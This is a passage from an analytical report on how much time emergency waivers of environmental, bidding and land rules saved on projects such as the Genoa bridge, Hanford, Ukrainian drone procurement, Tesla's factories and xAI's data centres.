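Italy went further after the Morandi bridge in Genoa collapsed and killed 43 people. On 28 September 2018 the government issued a decree-law, which takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament approves it within 60 days. The decree, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2018), created a special commissioner who could depart from any law except criminal law and binding EU rules. He could take possession of land immediately, leaving owners to pursue their claims separately. The motorway company responsible for the old bridge had to pay for the new one within 30 days of his request. If it did not, he could find someone else to advance the money. When parliament approved the decree in November, it also required him to obey the anti-mafia code, according to a later issue of the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2018).

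The government chose Genoa's mayor, Marco Bucci, as commissioner in early October. A decree by the Commissario Straordinario (2019) shows that he approved the technical specifications on 15 November and gave companies until 26 November to express interest, without publishing a call for bids. He chose the builders on 18 December. Blitz Quotidiano's *Ponte Morandi. Manager Bucci*, an opinion column, counts 33 days for that choice, against 91 days for the government to pass the decree waiving the rules and appoint him. Bucci could award the contract without open bidding because EU law already allows this in cases of extreme urgency, so Italy might have saved some of the same time without a special decree.

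Demolition began in February 2019, and the project got the go-ahead on 22 March, according to Domus' *The structure of the new bridge over the Polcevera has been completed* (2020). Webuild's *The main construction phases* dates the first foundation to 24 June and the first raised section of deck to 1 October. The builders worked day and night, including in the first months of the pandemic. When the parties signed the contract, Bucci expected a usable bridge by 15 April 2020, according to Blitz Quotidiano. The inauguration came on 3 August, 110 days after that date.

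The project took 720 days from the collapse to the inauguration, 594 of them after Bucci had chosen the builders. Italy's Agency for Territorial Cohesion estimated in 2018 that public works costing more than €100 million took nearly 16 years on average. The viaduct, which cost €202 million according to Domus' *The inauguration of the new bridge of Genoa* (2020), took about 14 years less. That difference overstates the time saved by waiving rules, because the average includes projects delayed for years by a lack of funding or an undecided route. Genoa had the money and the route from the start, and the architect Renzo Piano donated the design.

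### What remained in Baltimore

A container ship destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024. Federal officials exempted its replacement from a longer environmental review in July, according to the Maryland Transportation Authority's *Progress Dashboard*. Approving the exemption on the first day would have brought the opening forward by at most four months, or about 5 percent of the wait if the bridge opens at the end of 2030.

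The same authority also wants to replace the Chesapeake Bay Bridge. That plan won federal approval in November 2026 (Zawodny and Gardner, 2026, *Bigger, taller Bay Bridge replacement gets federal green light*). The environmental review had begun in 2017, so approval took about nine years instead of four months. The exemption explains some of the difference, but officials also spent years comparing places to cross the bay, and they had less reason to hurry because traffic could still use the old bridge.

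The Key Bridge still needed a design, and engineers completed 70 percent of it in 14 months. The Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) compares that with an average of seven years for other projects, though it doesn't name them. Wind tunnel tests and studies of the riverbed lasted until July 2025. The new bridge also has to let larger ships through. Its main span will be 1,665 feet, up from 1,200 feet on the old bridge, and its deck will be 230 feet above the water. It therefore needs taller towers, and fenders larger than a football field to protect them from ships.

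Waiving environmental or bidding rules does not speed up the work of driving piles into the riverbed. The towers will stand on hollow steel piles 8 feet wide and more than 200 feet long. By 1 October 2026, crews had finished 55 percent of these piles for the south tower and 26 percent for the north. The authority expects to complete both sets in spring 2027.

Less than two weeks after the Key Bridge collapsed, officials first estimated that rebuilding it would cost $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion, a range cited in Insurance Journal's *Estimate to Rebuild Baltimore’s Key Bridge Doubles to $5 Billion* (2025). The estimate is now $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. Congress agreed that the federal government would pay the full cost, but Maryland still had to agree on a price with its builder, Kiewit. They couldn't agree, and the state ended the partnership in April 2026, according to The Daily Record's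 *MD hopes to pick all new Key Bridge contractors by spring 2027* (2026). Maryland then split the remaining work into four contracts. It doesn't expect to award the largest, worth $3.5 billion to $4 billion, until spring 2027.

The failed price negotiation could therefore delay the bridge by more than the environmental review did. It has not caused a full year's delay so far, because Kiewit's crews are still driving piles while the state looks for a replacement. The first of the four new contracts, for $38.6 million of demolition, took about 12 weeks from the call for bids to the award, which CBS News' *Maryland awards contract for removal of remaining Key Bridge structures* reported in November. The opening date is also uncertain. The authority's chief engineer said in CBS News' *Leaders of Baltimore's Key Bridge rebuilding project give update and tour* that the state still had to see how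 quickly bidders thought they could build the bridge.

### A gas terminal in ten months

All five crossings replaced earlier ones, but Germany built a new facility under shortened rules in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened its gas supply. On 27 February Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG) at Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel, on the North Sea coast. He opened the Wilhelmshaven terminal on 17 December, less than ten months later.

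The LNG Acceleration Act took effect on 1 June. It let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals if this would help avert a gas shortage. It also cut the time for public objections and sent lawsuits straight to the highest administrative court. But workers had already driven the first pile on 5 May under an early permit.

The project was also simpler than a conventional terminal on land. The government chartered an existing ship that could turn the liquid back into gas, and the builders attached its berth to an existing jetty. They still had to lay about 26 kilometres of pipeline to the gas network.

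The energy company Uniper had dropped an earlier plan for a terminal at Wilhelmshaven before the war because too few customers would commit to using it. A faster permit alone would not have solved that problem. In 2022 the government also created the demand and accepted much of the financial risk.

Projects under the law could still run late. A second floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven was due in the winter of 2023–24 but did not begin regular operation until 2025. Environmental campaigners also fought the first terminal over chlorine in the seawater it discharged. The shortened process had given them less time to object to the chlorine before the terminal opened.

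### Land along the border

American officials have an even broader waiver for barriers on the Mexican border. Since 2005 the homeland security secretary has been able to waive any legal requirement that would slow their construction. Opponents can challenge a waiver only on constitutional grounds and must sue within 60 days. Successive secretaries have used this power to waive NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and dozens of other laws.

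Even with the waiver, the government has to acquire any land it doesn't own, and the Constitution requires it to pay for what it takes. In Texas, private owners hold much of the land along the border. Before building there, officials have to find the owners, survey the land, check who has legal title and make an offer. If an owner refuses, the government can use eminent domain, but it still needs a court's permission to take possession.

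The Government Accountability Office reported in November 2020 that the government had acquired 135 private tracts, or groups of tracts, for the border barrier by that July and was still trying to acquire 991 more. Most were in southern Texas. Agencies had built most of the new barrier on land the government already controlled, chiefly in Arizona, New Mexico and California. President Biden stopped construction in January 2021, before officials had acquired many of the remaining tracts. The waiver of environmental law saved no time on those tracts because the government never built there.

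Skipping environmental and cultural reviews also led to damage where construction went ahead. GAO reported in 2023 that contractors had used explosives at Monument Hill in Arizona, a site sacred to the Tohono O'odham Nation.

### How much of the saving came from the waiver

None of these projects can be compared with an identical one that went through the ordinary process, so the time saved by waiving rules can only be estimated. The estimates below exclude time saved by bonuses, simpler designs and longer shifts.

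| Project | Saving from the waiver alone | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica Freeway | Up to about 3 months | Ordinary bidding takes four months |
| I-35W | Little | The state would have used the same exemptions and type of contract anyway |
| I-95 | 0 to 3 months | At most, bidding takes as long as it did for the recent demolition contract in Baltimore |
| Genoa | 5 to 14 months | Ordinary bidding and access to land take 9 to 18 months, against the actual four |
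| Key Bridge | Little | The environmental exemption already existed |
| Wilhelmshaven | 1 to 2 years | Ordinary approval takes 18 to 30 months, against about six |

The assumptions about Genoa and Wilhelmshaven are especially uncertain, and different ones could easily double or halve the result. Waivers seem to have saved months rather than years for bridges on an existing site. The waiver at Wilhelmshaven probably saved more because a new facility would normally have needed a full review. A waiver might save even more on a project like the SunZia power line, which spent 15 years getting approvals, but only if it also applied to the Defense Department and the other bodies whose consent the line needed.

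The bridge repairs also had almost no opponents. Commuters and businesses wanted the old road back, and people nearby had already lived with its noise. A new power line or data centre changes its surroundings, so people still have reasons to object when formal hearings are suspended. They may go to court instead, as opponents did when the Interior Department used its emergency procedure in Utah and Montana.

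Famous repairs are also a biased sample, because governors celebrate the projects that finish early and advocates then cite those as examples of what waivers can do. Fewer people cite slower projects, such as the second terminal at Wilhelmshaven.

Some of the speed may also have come from delaying other projects. When a steel manufacturer makes girders for I-95 first, another customer may have to wait longer. A state can send its best engineers and dozens of police officers to one site for 12 days, but it can't do that for every bridge it plans to replace. Outside wartime, few governments have tried to give such priority to a large part of their construction at once.

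## What did wartime governments suspend, and what still took time?

During the Second World War, the US government gave military projects priority over most other construction. Congress suspended purchasing rules, let agencies occupy land before agreeing on a price, and let officials decide which orders a factory filled first. Officials also influenced where people could work.

| Change | What it removed from a schedule | What still took time |
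|---|---|---|
| First War Powers Act, December 1941 | Advertising for bids, comparing them and settling every term before work started | Getting money from Congress, choosing a company, production |
| Second War Powers Act, March 1942: land | Waiting for a price before building | Going to court for possession, moving people out |
| Second War Powers Act, March 1942: priorities | Waiting behind civilian orders | Production, and waiting behind other military orders |
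| Manpower controls, mainly from 1942 | Losing some workers to less important employers | Finding, moving, housing and training workers |

### Starting before the contract was complete

Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the *First War Powers Act, 1941* (U.S. Congress, 1941) let the president exempt war agencies from the laws on making and changing contracts. *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) passed this power to the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which bought merchant ships. They no longer had to advertise or seek competing bids, and they could start with a letter of intent.

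A letter contract typically promised to cover a company's costs, up to a limit, while the full contract was being negotiated. If negotiations took four months and equipping a factory took a year, a company with a letter contract could order its machines on the first day and have the factory ready after 12 months instead of 16.

To discourage companies from running up costs, Roosevelt's order banned contracts that paid a percentage of actual costs, and usually limited fixed fees to 7 percent of the estimated cost. Under that limit, a company on a job estimated at $10 million could earn at most $700,000, even if the cost rose to $15 million. The order also left the laws on wages and working hours in force. In April 1942 Congress let the government reclaim excessive profits, so officials could sign contracts quickly and correct some bad prices later.

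### Land and places in the queue

The Second War Powers Act (U.S. Congress, 1942) let agencies occupy land as soon as they asked a court for permission to take it, so construction didn't have to wait for a verdict on the price. A 1931 law already let the government take ownership before a trial if it deposited an estimated payment, so the new power probably saved less time than it seems.

The Act also let the president put military orders ahead of others and divide up scarce materials. Priority helped a military customer waiting behind a car maker, but it didn't increase the supply of steel. If a mill makes 100 tonnes a month and has top-priority orders for 150, some top-priority customers must wait. By 1942 agencies had issued so many high priority ratings that having one no longer guaranteed prompt delivery. In July of that year the Maritime Commission cancelled an order for 200 cargo ships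 from the Higgins company in New Orleans because there was too little steel. Officials later allotted fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium to each program.

Historians caution that mobilisation began well before Pearl Harbor. A June 1940 law let the Navy negotiate contracts for ships and aircraft without bids. The next month the U.S. Congress let the Army hire construction engineers outside civil service rules, and in October 1941 it let the president requisition property for defence. Factories and shipyards had also been expanding since 1940. Measuring from December 1941 therefore makes American industry look faster than it was.

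### Hanford month by month

The Hanford site in Washington State produced plutonium for the atomic bomb. Its builders had almost unlimited money and the president's support, so the delays they still faced are good evidence of what money and political support could not remove. The main record is the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the bomb project.

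| Month | What happened | Effect on waiting |
|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | The chemical company DuPont starts work under a letter contract | No wait for bids or a full contract |
| January 1943 | Engineers finish the site report on the 2nd, and the Army finishes its revised land appraisal on the 23rd | Choosing the site is quick but still takes weeks |
| February | The war secretary orders the land purchase on the 8th, and a judge grants possession on the 23rd | No wait for agreement on prices |
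| March | Construction starts on the 18th | Recruitment is only beginning |
| April | Residents of the most urgent areas have to leave by the 28th | Moving people takes about two months |
| May | The government files its first claim to ownership on the 20th | Legal work continues during construction |
| June | Roosevelt asks whether the plant could go elsewhere | A possible veto passes without stopping work |
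| July | The Army orders out all remaining owners on the 5th | The last farms become available |
| August | Recruiters widen their search for skilled workers | The shortage persists |
| September | The standard week rises from 48 to 54 hours | Longer hours make up for part of the shortage |
| October | The first trial over land prices begins | The dispute continues without stopping work |
| November | The project offers to refund workers' train fares if they stay | Recruitment and turnover remain problems |
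| December 1943 to May 1944 | The workforce grows, and officials investigate why so many people leave | Turnover persists |
| June | The workforce peaks at 45,090 | It has taken 15 months to reach full size |
| July and August | Recruiters cover the whole country, and the Army agrees to release plumbers | Some trades are still short |
| September 1944 | The first reactor starts on the 26th | Construction has taken most of the time |

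Construction began 75 days after the site report, and the first reactor started 558 days after that. The period before construction was therefore about 12 percent of the total time, compared with 85 percent for the SunZia power line. This difference does not measure the effect of the wartime waivers, because many of today's approvals, including NEPA reviews, did not exist in 1943.

The reactor also had a technical problem that officials could not fix by waiving rules. Within about a day of starting, it lost power because a product of the nuclear reaction was absorbing neutrons. DuPont had built in about 500 extra fuel channels as a precaution, but it took workers until December to bring them into use.

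### Taking the farms first and arguing about prices later

About 1,500 people lived on the Hanford site. *Hanford Site Acquisition*, an account from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), says that about 2,000 owners held more than 3,000 pieces of land there. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* says that residents had 30 to 90 days to leave.

The Army could have emptied the site sooner, but much of the land had float because large-scale construction was unlikely before the summer. Officials let many farmers stay to tend their crops and hoped this would reduce opposition. The delay gave owners time to organise, and an unusually good harvest gave them an argument for higher prices. Prisoners gathered much of the crop after the Army removed the farmers.

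Congress also heard complaints about the seizures, at a time when the government feared food shortages. When Roosevelt asked about moving the plant, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the war secretary that no other place in the country was as suitable. The secretary then called Roosevelt and settled the matter. Developers of a modern power line may need to persuade dozens of bodies rather than one very powerful person.

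In the land trials, juries often awarded owners more than they had asked for. The Justice Department promised new appraisals in October 1944. The Army's Manhattan District history says the original ones were sound, but the department was clearly unwilling to rely on them. An official quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Evicted from the Land* recalled that waiting for the harvest had made the land far more expensive, but OSTI puts the final cost not much above the original estimate of $5.1 million.

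At the end of 1946, almost four years after the judge had granted the government possession of the Hanford land, 237 land cases were still open. Hanford had already produced the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The disputes still took years under the wartime rules, but construction didn't have to wait for them to be settled.

### A quarter of a million interviews

Recruiters for Hanford interviewed 262,040 people and hired about 36 percent of them. The 94,307 hired were more than twice the peak workforce. In a month-long trial in which government job offices hired people directly, 1,414 people accepted jobs and 1,123 of them reached the site. About half of those who quit or lost their jobs had been there for four weeks or less.

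Workers kept leaving the camp, which was in a remote desert and had few family homes, extreme temperatures and frequent dust storms. So many quit after a storm that workers called the dust "termination powder". At first, the Army had put nearly all its builders to work on the plant and provided only basic facilities in the camp. As the camp filled, this choice began to threaten the plant, because builders were leaving almost as soon as they had learned their way around. The Army had to add housing, shops and entertainment.

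Manpower controls helped less than one might expect. According to the Manhattan District, workers who left an essential job without permission could, in principle, not get another for 60 days. Government job offices also sent applicants to high-priority employers first. But in spring 1943 the War Manpower Commission refused to order its local offices to favour Hanford over all other employers, because they were also supplying workers to other war plants. A DuPont recruiter told Voices of the Manhattan Project that the company at first did little recruiting on the Pacific coast because the aircraft industry needed the workers there.

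Hanford also competed for materials. It did not receive AA-1, the highest routine priority rating, until July 1944, and officials approved about 1,000 requests for a higher rating than the project normally had.

Officials made separate agreements to get skilled workers. The electricians' union and the War Department arranged for other employers to lend more than 300 electricians and linemen for 90 days, with their old jobs and seniority protected. The Army released nearly 200 plumbers from military service. Unions let members do work that normally belonged to another trade, and the Manhattan District doubted that the project would have finished on schedule without that concession. Strikes and other stoppages accounted for only 15,060 of 126 million working hours.

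American unions had promised not to strike during the war, but about half a million coal miners went on strike in 1943. Congress responded with a law that let the president seize factories where workers were on strike. The law also created a new minimum wait by requiring 30 days' notice and a vote before a strike in a war plant.

### Shipyards full of beginners

American shipyards employed fewer than 200,000 people in mid-1940 and about 1.7 million at their peak in 1943. The yards could not find that many experienced shipbuilders, so they changed the work to suit beginners.

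A wartime shipyard could teach a newcomer one kind of weld in a few weeks, without a full apprenticeship. Builders made large sections of a ship on the ground and turned them so that newcomers could weld flat seams, while experienced welders did the harder vertical and overhead ones. A government program called Training Within Industry gave supervisors a ten-hour course on how to break a job into steps, demonstrate it and watch the learner try. The program awarded more than 1.6 million certificates across American industry for this and its other courses.

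The gains were largest for Liberty ships, simple cargo ships that many yards built to the same design. The first took 244 days from laying the keel to delivery in 1941. By 1943 a typical ship took about six weeks. One yard launched a ship in under five days in November 1942, but that was a publicity effort with far more preparation than usual and was not representative of ordinary production.

Training explained only part of the improvement. Yards also gained cranes, larger assembly areas and a steadier supply of steel. The economist Peter Thompson later estimated that new equipment accounted for a large part of the gain that earlier studies had credited to experience. Building the same ship hundreds of times also helped, but a one-off power plant offers few chances to learn through repetition.

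Like Hanford, shipyards had trouble housing their workers. Near Portland, Oregon, the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser and the federal government built a new town, Vanport, which opened in December 1942 and eventually housed about 40,000 people. Turnover stayed high, so yards had to keep training replacements.

Racial discrimination also wasted workers. The boilermakers' union, which controlled many shipyard jobs, put Black workers in separate branches with fewer rights. In 1944 California's supreme court ruled that the union could not both deny them full membership and have them fired for refusing to join a separate branch.

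Some Liberty ships developed serious cracks, and a few broke in two. Investigators mainly blamed brittle steel and hull design, though poor welding contributed. It would be unfair to blame the trainees for most of these failures.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's parliament approved martial law on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Four days later the government let public bodies buy from suppliers without competitive bidding. It restored more of the normal procedure for civilian purchases that October and issued separate wartime rules for military purchases in November.

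Faster contracts alone were not enough for drones, because the military also had to approve each model. In March 2023 the government simplified this approval and let drone makers earn up to 25 percent profit on state contracts. In April it launched Brave1, an organisation that helps inventors get grants and test their products with the military. Officials said approvals that had taken a year or more now took weeks. In July 2025 the Defence Ministry began a trial that let 12 brigades choose drones from an online marketplace at state expense.

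Ukraine had a handful of established drone makers before the invasion and about 200 by 2024. The ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. The new rules don't account for all of this growth, because demand and funding rose enormously at the same time and volunteers had already built many drones without state contracts.

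Faster approval should matter more for a small drone than for a reactor. A workshop can assemble a drone from imported parts within days. If approving a new model takes 12 months and making the first batch takes one month, cutting the approval to one month reduces the total from 13 months to two. For the Hanford reactor, removing all 75 days before construction would have made the project only about 1.13 times as fast.

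Once approvals were quicker, money and parts became more important limits. Manufacturers said they could make far more drones than the government could afford, and many depended on parts from China, which began restricting their export in 2023. Corruption was another danger. In August 2025 Ukrainian investigators accused a member of parliament and several officials of taking part in a scheme that inflated the prices of drones and jamming equipment by up to 30 percent.

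### Temporary powers and permanent losses

These governments could suspend so much because most people agreed on the danger. Congress declared war on Japan with only one vote against. Congress probably also found it easier to give the president such powers because they had an end date. The contract powers would lapse six months after the war, and Congress could end them sooner without the president's signature. The Second War Powers Act set most of its powers to expire at the end of 1944. Congress extended them, but according to the U.S. Code (2001), agencies could no longer use the land power after 28 December 1945.

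A power with an end date can still be revived or renewed. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10210* shows that Congress revived the contract waiver in January 1951, during the Korean War. Ukraine's parliament has to keep renewing martial law, usually for 90 days at a time. But the country holds no national elections while martial law is in force, so voters can't replace the legislators who renew it.

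Most Americans made some sacrifice for the war, but particular groups lost rights. Hanford's managers got labour officials to postpone union elections because public hearings might have revealed secrets. The Hanford camp housed Black workers separately, although Roosevelt's contracting order banned racial discrimination. The Manhattan District claimed that Black residents had asked for this. Fear of the enemy also led the government to imprison about 120,000 Japanese Americans, which did not speed up production.

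At Hanford, farmers could go to court for a better price for their land, but not to get their farms back. Army engineers cut down the orchards after the harvest. Native Americans lost access to land where the Yakama had long spent the winter. The site became so contaminated that the Energy Department expects the cleanup to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

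## Can a project escape the wait by building elsewhere?

A replacement bridge has to go roughly where the old one did, but a factory or data centre can often go somewhere else. Its owner can look for a country, state or county where officials decide faster, fewer people can object, or a suitable building already exists.

A choice of places helps a developer for the same reason that a series of vetoes hurts one. Suppose a company could build in any of ten counties, each with only a 10 percent chance of approving the project. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves is

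1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The real chance is probably lower, because counties watch each other and a refusal in one can encourage refusals nearby.

### Tesla in Shanghai and near Berlin

Tesla built car factories in Shanghai and in Grünheide, a small municipality southeast of Berlin, within a few years of each other.

| | Shanghai | Grünheide |
|---|---|---|
| Deal signed or plan announced | July 2018 | 12 November 2019 |
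| Land | October 2018 | January 2020 |
| First work on the site | December 2018 | February 2020 |
| Start of building | 7 January 2019 | Spring 2020 |
| Official approval | First phase passes inspection in August 2019 | Final permit on 4 March 2022 |
| First cars handed over | 30 December 2019 | 22 March 2022 |

The main Shanghai dates come from the city government (SHEITC, *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*, 2020) and Bloomberg (*Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai*, 2019). Liao reports the August inspection in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line* (2019). For Grünheide, the state chancellery counted 843 days from announcement to final permit (Staatskanzlei Brandenburg, *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik*, 2022).

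Tesla's Shanghai factory took about 17 months from the deal to the first cars, and its Grünheide factory took about 28 months from the announcement. Construction began roughly half a year after the deal in Shanghai and after the announcement in Grünheide, so the difference arose after that.

Tesla could start early in Germany because the law lets officials allow work before they decide on the permit. The officials must expect to approve the project, and the company must promise to restore the site if they refuse. Tesla received 19 of these provisional approvals, which covered most of the buildings and much of the machinery, and it made up to 2,000 car bodies as a test.

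The final permit took longer. The procedure opened on 3 January 2020, and Tesla then changed its plans several times, according to the state environment ministry's press release *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (Ministerium für Landwirtschaft, Umwelt und Klimaschutz, 2022). Officials put the documents out for public inspection again in June 2020 and June 2021, partly because Tesla had added a battery plant. They discussed 414 objections at a hearing in autumn 2020 and had to consider 813 in the last round. Tesla submitted its final documents in December 2021, and officials issued the permit within about three months.

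Local people worried most about water and trees. The permit has more than 400 conditions, 96 of them on drinking water, waste water and rainwater. A court stopped the tree felling for a few days in February 2020. By March 2022 Tesla had felled 164 hectares of forest, and it had to plant almost twice that area elsewhere.

Starting work before the final permit can weaken the right to object. The lawyer Teßmer (2023) describes this tension between early starts and effective legal protection in *Spannungsverhältnis zwischen vorzeitigem Maßnahmebeginn und effektivem Rechtsschutz*. Anyone who objected to the final permit did so after the trees were gone and the factories were nearly finished.

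Judging by Tesla's own documents, the wait for the permit may have delayed the factory's opening by anywhere from no time to about eight months. In a brief to a German court, Tesla complained that it still had no permit 16 months after applying. It had hoped to open in July 2021, about eight months before it did. But in a later report on its test runs, Tesla argued that quality requirements would have ruled out regular production at the beginning of March 2022 anyway. Tesla wrote that report to show that it had not begun operating illegally, so it had a reason to stress that the factory wasn't ready.

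The factories also differed in ways that had little to do with permits. Shanghai's first phase was for 150,000 cars a year and Grünheide's for up to 500,000. The pandemic began just as Tesla was starting work in Germany, after the Shanghai plant had delivered its first cars. Tesla had been talking to Shanghai's government since at least June 2017, and China had to drop its rule that foreign carmakers needed a local partner before Tesla could own the plant outright. Counting from those talks, Shanghai took about 30 months. Comparing that with Grünheide isn't fair either, because the Grünheide count leaves out Tesla's earlier search for a European site.

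China had approval delays too. Saleem reports in *Tesla has Commenced Model 3 Deliveries From its Shanghai Gigafactory* that Tesla's plant began production in October 2019 but that deliveries had to wait for government approvals.

The German procedure was still slow when Tesla wanted to expand. The authorities published the application in July 2023 (Amtsblatt für Brandenburg, *Wesentliche Änderung einer Anlage für den Bau und die Montage von Elektrofahrzeugen*, 2023) and issued the first partial permit 15 months later (Landesamt für Umwelt, *Genehmigungsbescheid*, 2024).

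### xAI in Memphis and Mississippi

Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) says it built its first large data centre in Memphis in about 122 days and doubled it in another 92. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* explains that the company moved into a vacant Electrolux factory, so the 122 days don't include constructing a building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives a six-month timeline for the first 200 megawatts at a second Memphis site, compared with about 15 months for large clusters built by other companies.

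The old factory xAI moved into didn't have enough power. The regional power authority approved a 150-megawatt supply only in November 2024, months after the move, and xAI ran gas turbines on the site. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said as many as 35 of them lacked permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

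For the second site, xAI put its turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different state regulator.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's regulator writes that it understands the turbines to be mobile and temporary, and requires no air permit |
| August to December 2025 | xAI installs turbines, at least 27 of which are on site by April, according to the NAACP |
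| January 2026 | The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejects the idea that such turbines are exempt as mobile equipment |
| March 2026 | The state approves a permanent plant with 41 turbines |
| April 2026 | The NAACP sues over the temporary turbines |
| June 2026 | The Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the case |
| July 2026 | An agreed order sets out the removal of 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 |
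| October 2026 | A judge refuses requests from the Justice Department and xAI to dismiss the case |
| November 2026 | The state upholds the permanent plant's permit, and the federal government asks for leave to appeal |

HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026) reports that hundreds of residents attended the public hearings before the March decision and all opposed the plant. The state could still approve it because nobody at a hearing has a veto. Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026) reports that the permit board confirmed its decision after another hearing in November.

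The temporary turbines let xAI generate power at least seven months before it could have started building the permanent plant. If replacing them takes until July 2027, as *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026) describes, xAI could have had power nearly two years before the permanent plant was finished. The permanent plant is late. The state's exemption lasted 12 months, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that officials gave some of the temporary units another five months because of the delay.

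Judge Debra Brown ruled on 30 October that the turbines were not mobile under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to order the turbines to stop. The Justice Department had argued that the data centre supports military operations, but Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* quotes Brown's view that national security was not relevant to the case. The government asked to appeal on 30 November (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*), when the first turbines had been running for more than a year.

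### Choosing a place and starting without permission

Speed can come from choosing a convenient site, or from starting before officials have decided. The second option ranges from lawful to plainly prohibited.

| What the company did | Where | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reused an empty factory | Memphis | A lawful choice of site |
| Built under provisional approvals | Grünheide | Lawful, with the company bearing the risk of refusal |
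| Ran turbines after a regulator said they needed no permit | Southaven | A federal judge disagreed with the regulator, and the case continues |
| Started construction without water permits | Southaven | The state alleges violations, and the company is negotiating a settlement |

The last row concerns land for the power plant and a planned $20 billion data centre. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that inspectors confirmed the work in July 2026 and that the penalty can reach $25,000 a day. SpaceX told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million.

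That is about 0.03 percent of the planned investment. If the finished data centre earned 10 percent of its cost each year, it would bring in about $5.5 million a day, so opening little more than a day sooner would cover the fine. A fine that small is close to a fee for not waiting. Federal air law is harsher, with maximum penalties of more than $120,000 a day for each violation. If a court treated 27 turbines as separate violations for a year, the maximum would exceed $1 billion, although judges usually impose far less.

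A court order to switch off the turbines would be more serious for xAI than most fines, since the data centre would lose power. In *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the two October rulings to matter for other data centres too. If higher courts uphold them, a developer won't be able to rely on a friendly state regulator's reading of federal law.

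### How a special economic zone saves time

A *special economic zone* is an area where a government applies different, usually lighter, rules to attract investment. Zones shorten approvals in several ways.

Many places have a single office that handles every permit. This can save a lot of time if the office gets agencies to work on their permits in parallel, but almost none if it only forwards the forms to agencies that still wait for one another.

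The government can also prepare the land before any investor arrives, by settling ownership, studying the soil and wildlife, and laying pipes and cables. The developer then skips the wait because this work is already done. But prepared land can run out, and preparing the next plot takes the full time.

A few zones, such as the financial zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own courts. The courts in those two cities work in English, are based on common law, and mainly hear commercial disputes. They can reassure a foreign lender that a contract will be enforced, but they do much less to resolve objections to a power plant's noise.

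Tesla's second Shanghai factory, a battery plant, shows how quickly a project can move in a special zone, in this case the Lin-gang Special Area, which China created in August 2019. The construction permit took about five months, counting from December 2023, when the project began using the zone's streamlined approval service, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024). CCPIT's *Tesla secures major construction permit* (2024) gives a figure of less than three months, but counts from the company's agreement with the local government. Construction began on 23 May 2024, and the first product came nine months later, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

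Tesla's first Shanghai factory had been under construction for half a year when the Special Area opened, so the zone wasn't responsible for it. City officials had already removed the obstacles to building it.

Evidence on zones in general is mixed. The UN's trade and development agency counted almost 5,400 of them in 2019. A World Bank study that used lights at night to measure growth found little sign that the typical zone grew faster than the country around it. Chinese zones did better. The economist Jin Wang compared cities that received zones at different times and found that zones brought in new foreign investment, though later zones had smaller benefits. These studies measure growth and investment rather than approval time, and a zone could halve the wait for a permit without attracting any businesses.

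### Zones for AI data centres

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites to host them, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Because the land is federal, a county board is less likely to block a project there. But leasing federal land can require a NEPA review, so the sites save time only if the department keeps its reviews short.

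Britain named its first AI Growth Zone in January 2025, at the Culham fusion research centre near Oxford, and added others in north-east England and Wales that year. The government promised the zones faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The help with grid connections probably matters more, since a data centre with planning permission still can't run without power.

The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Emirati government can provide land and energy with little local opposition, but it still needed American permission to import advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest processors for G42, the Emirati company behind the campus. A developer building there would still have had to wait for American approval, though six months is short compared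 with most of the waits for power lines.

### What a new location leaves in place

Building elsewhere does not shorten the wait for equipment, because manufacturers have the same backlog wherever their customers build. The wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report cited by The Vanguard USA. Skilled workers can also be harder to find in a new place, as TSMC discovered in Arizona.

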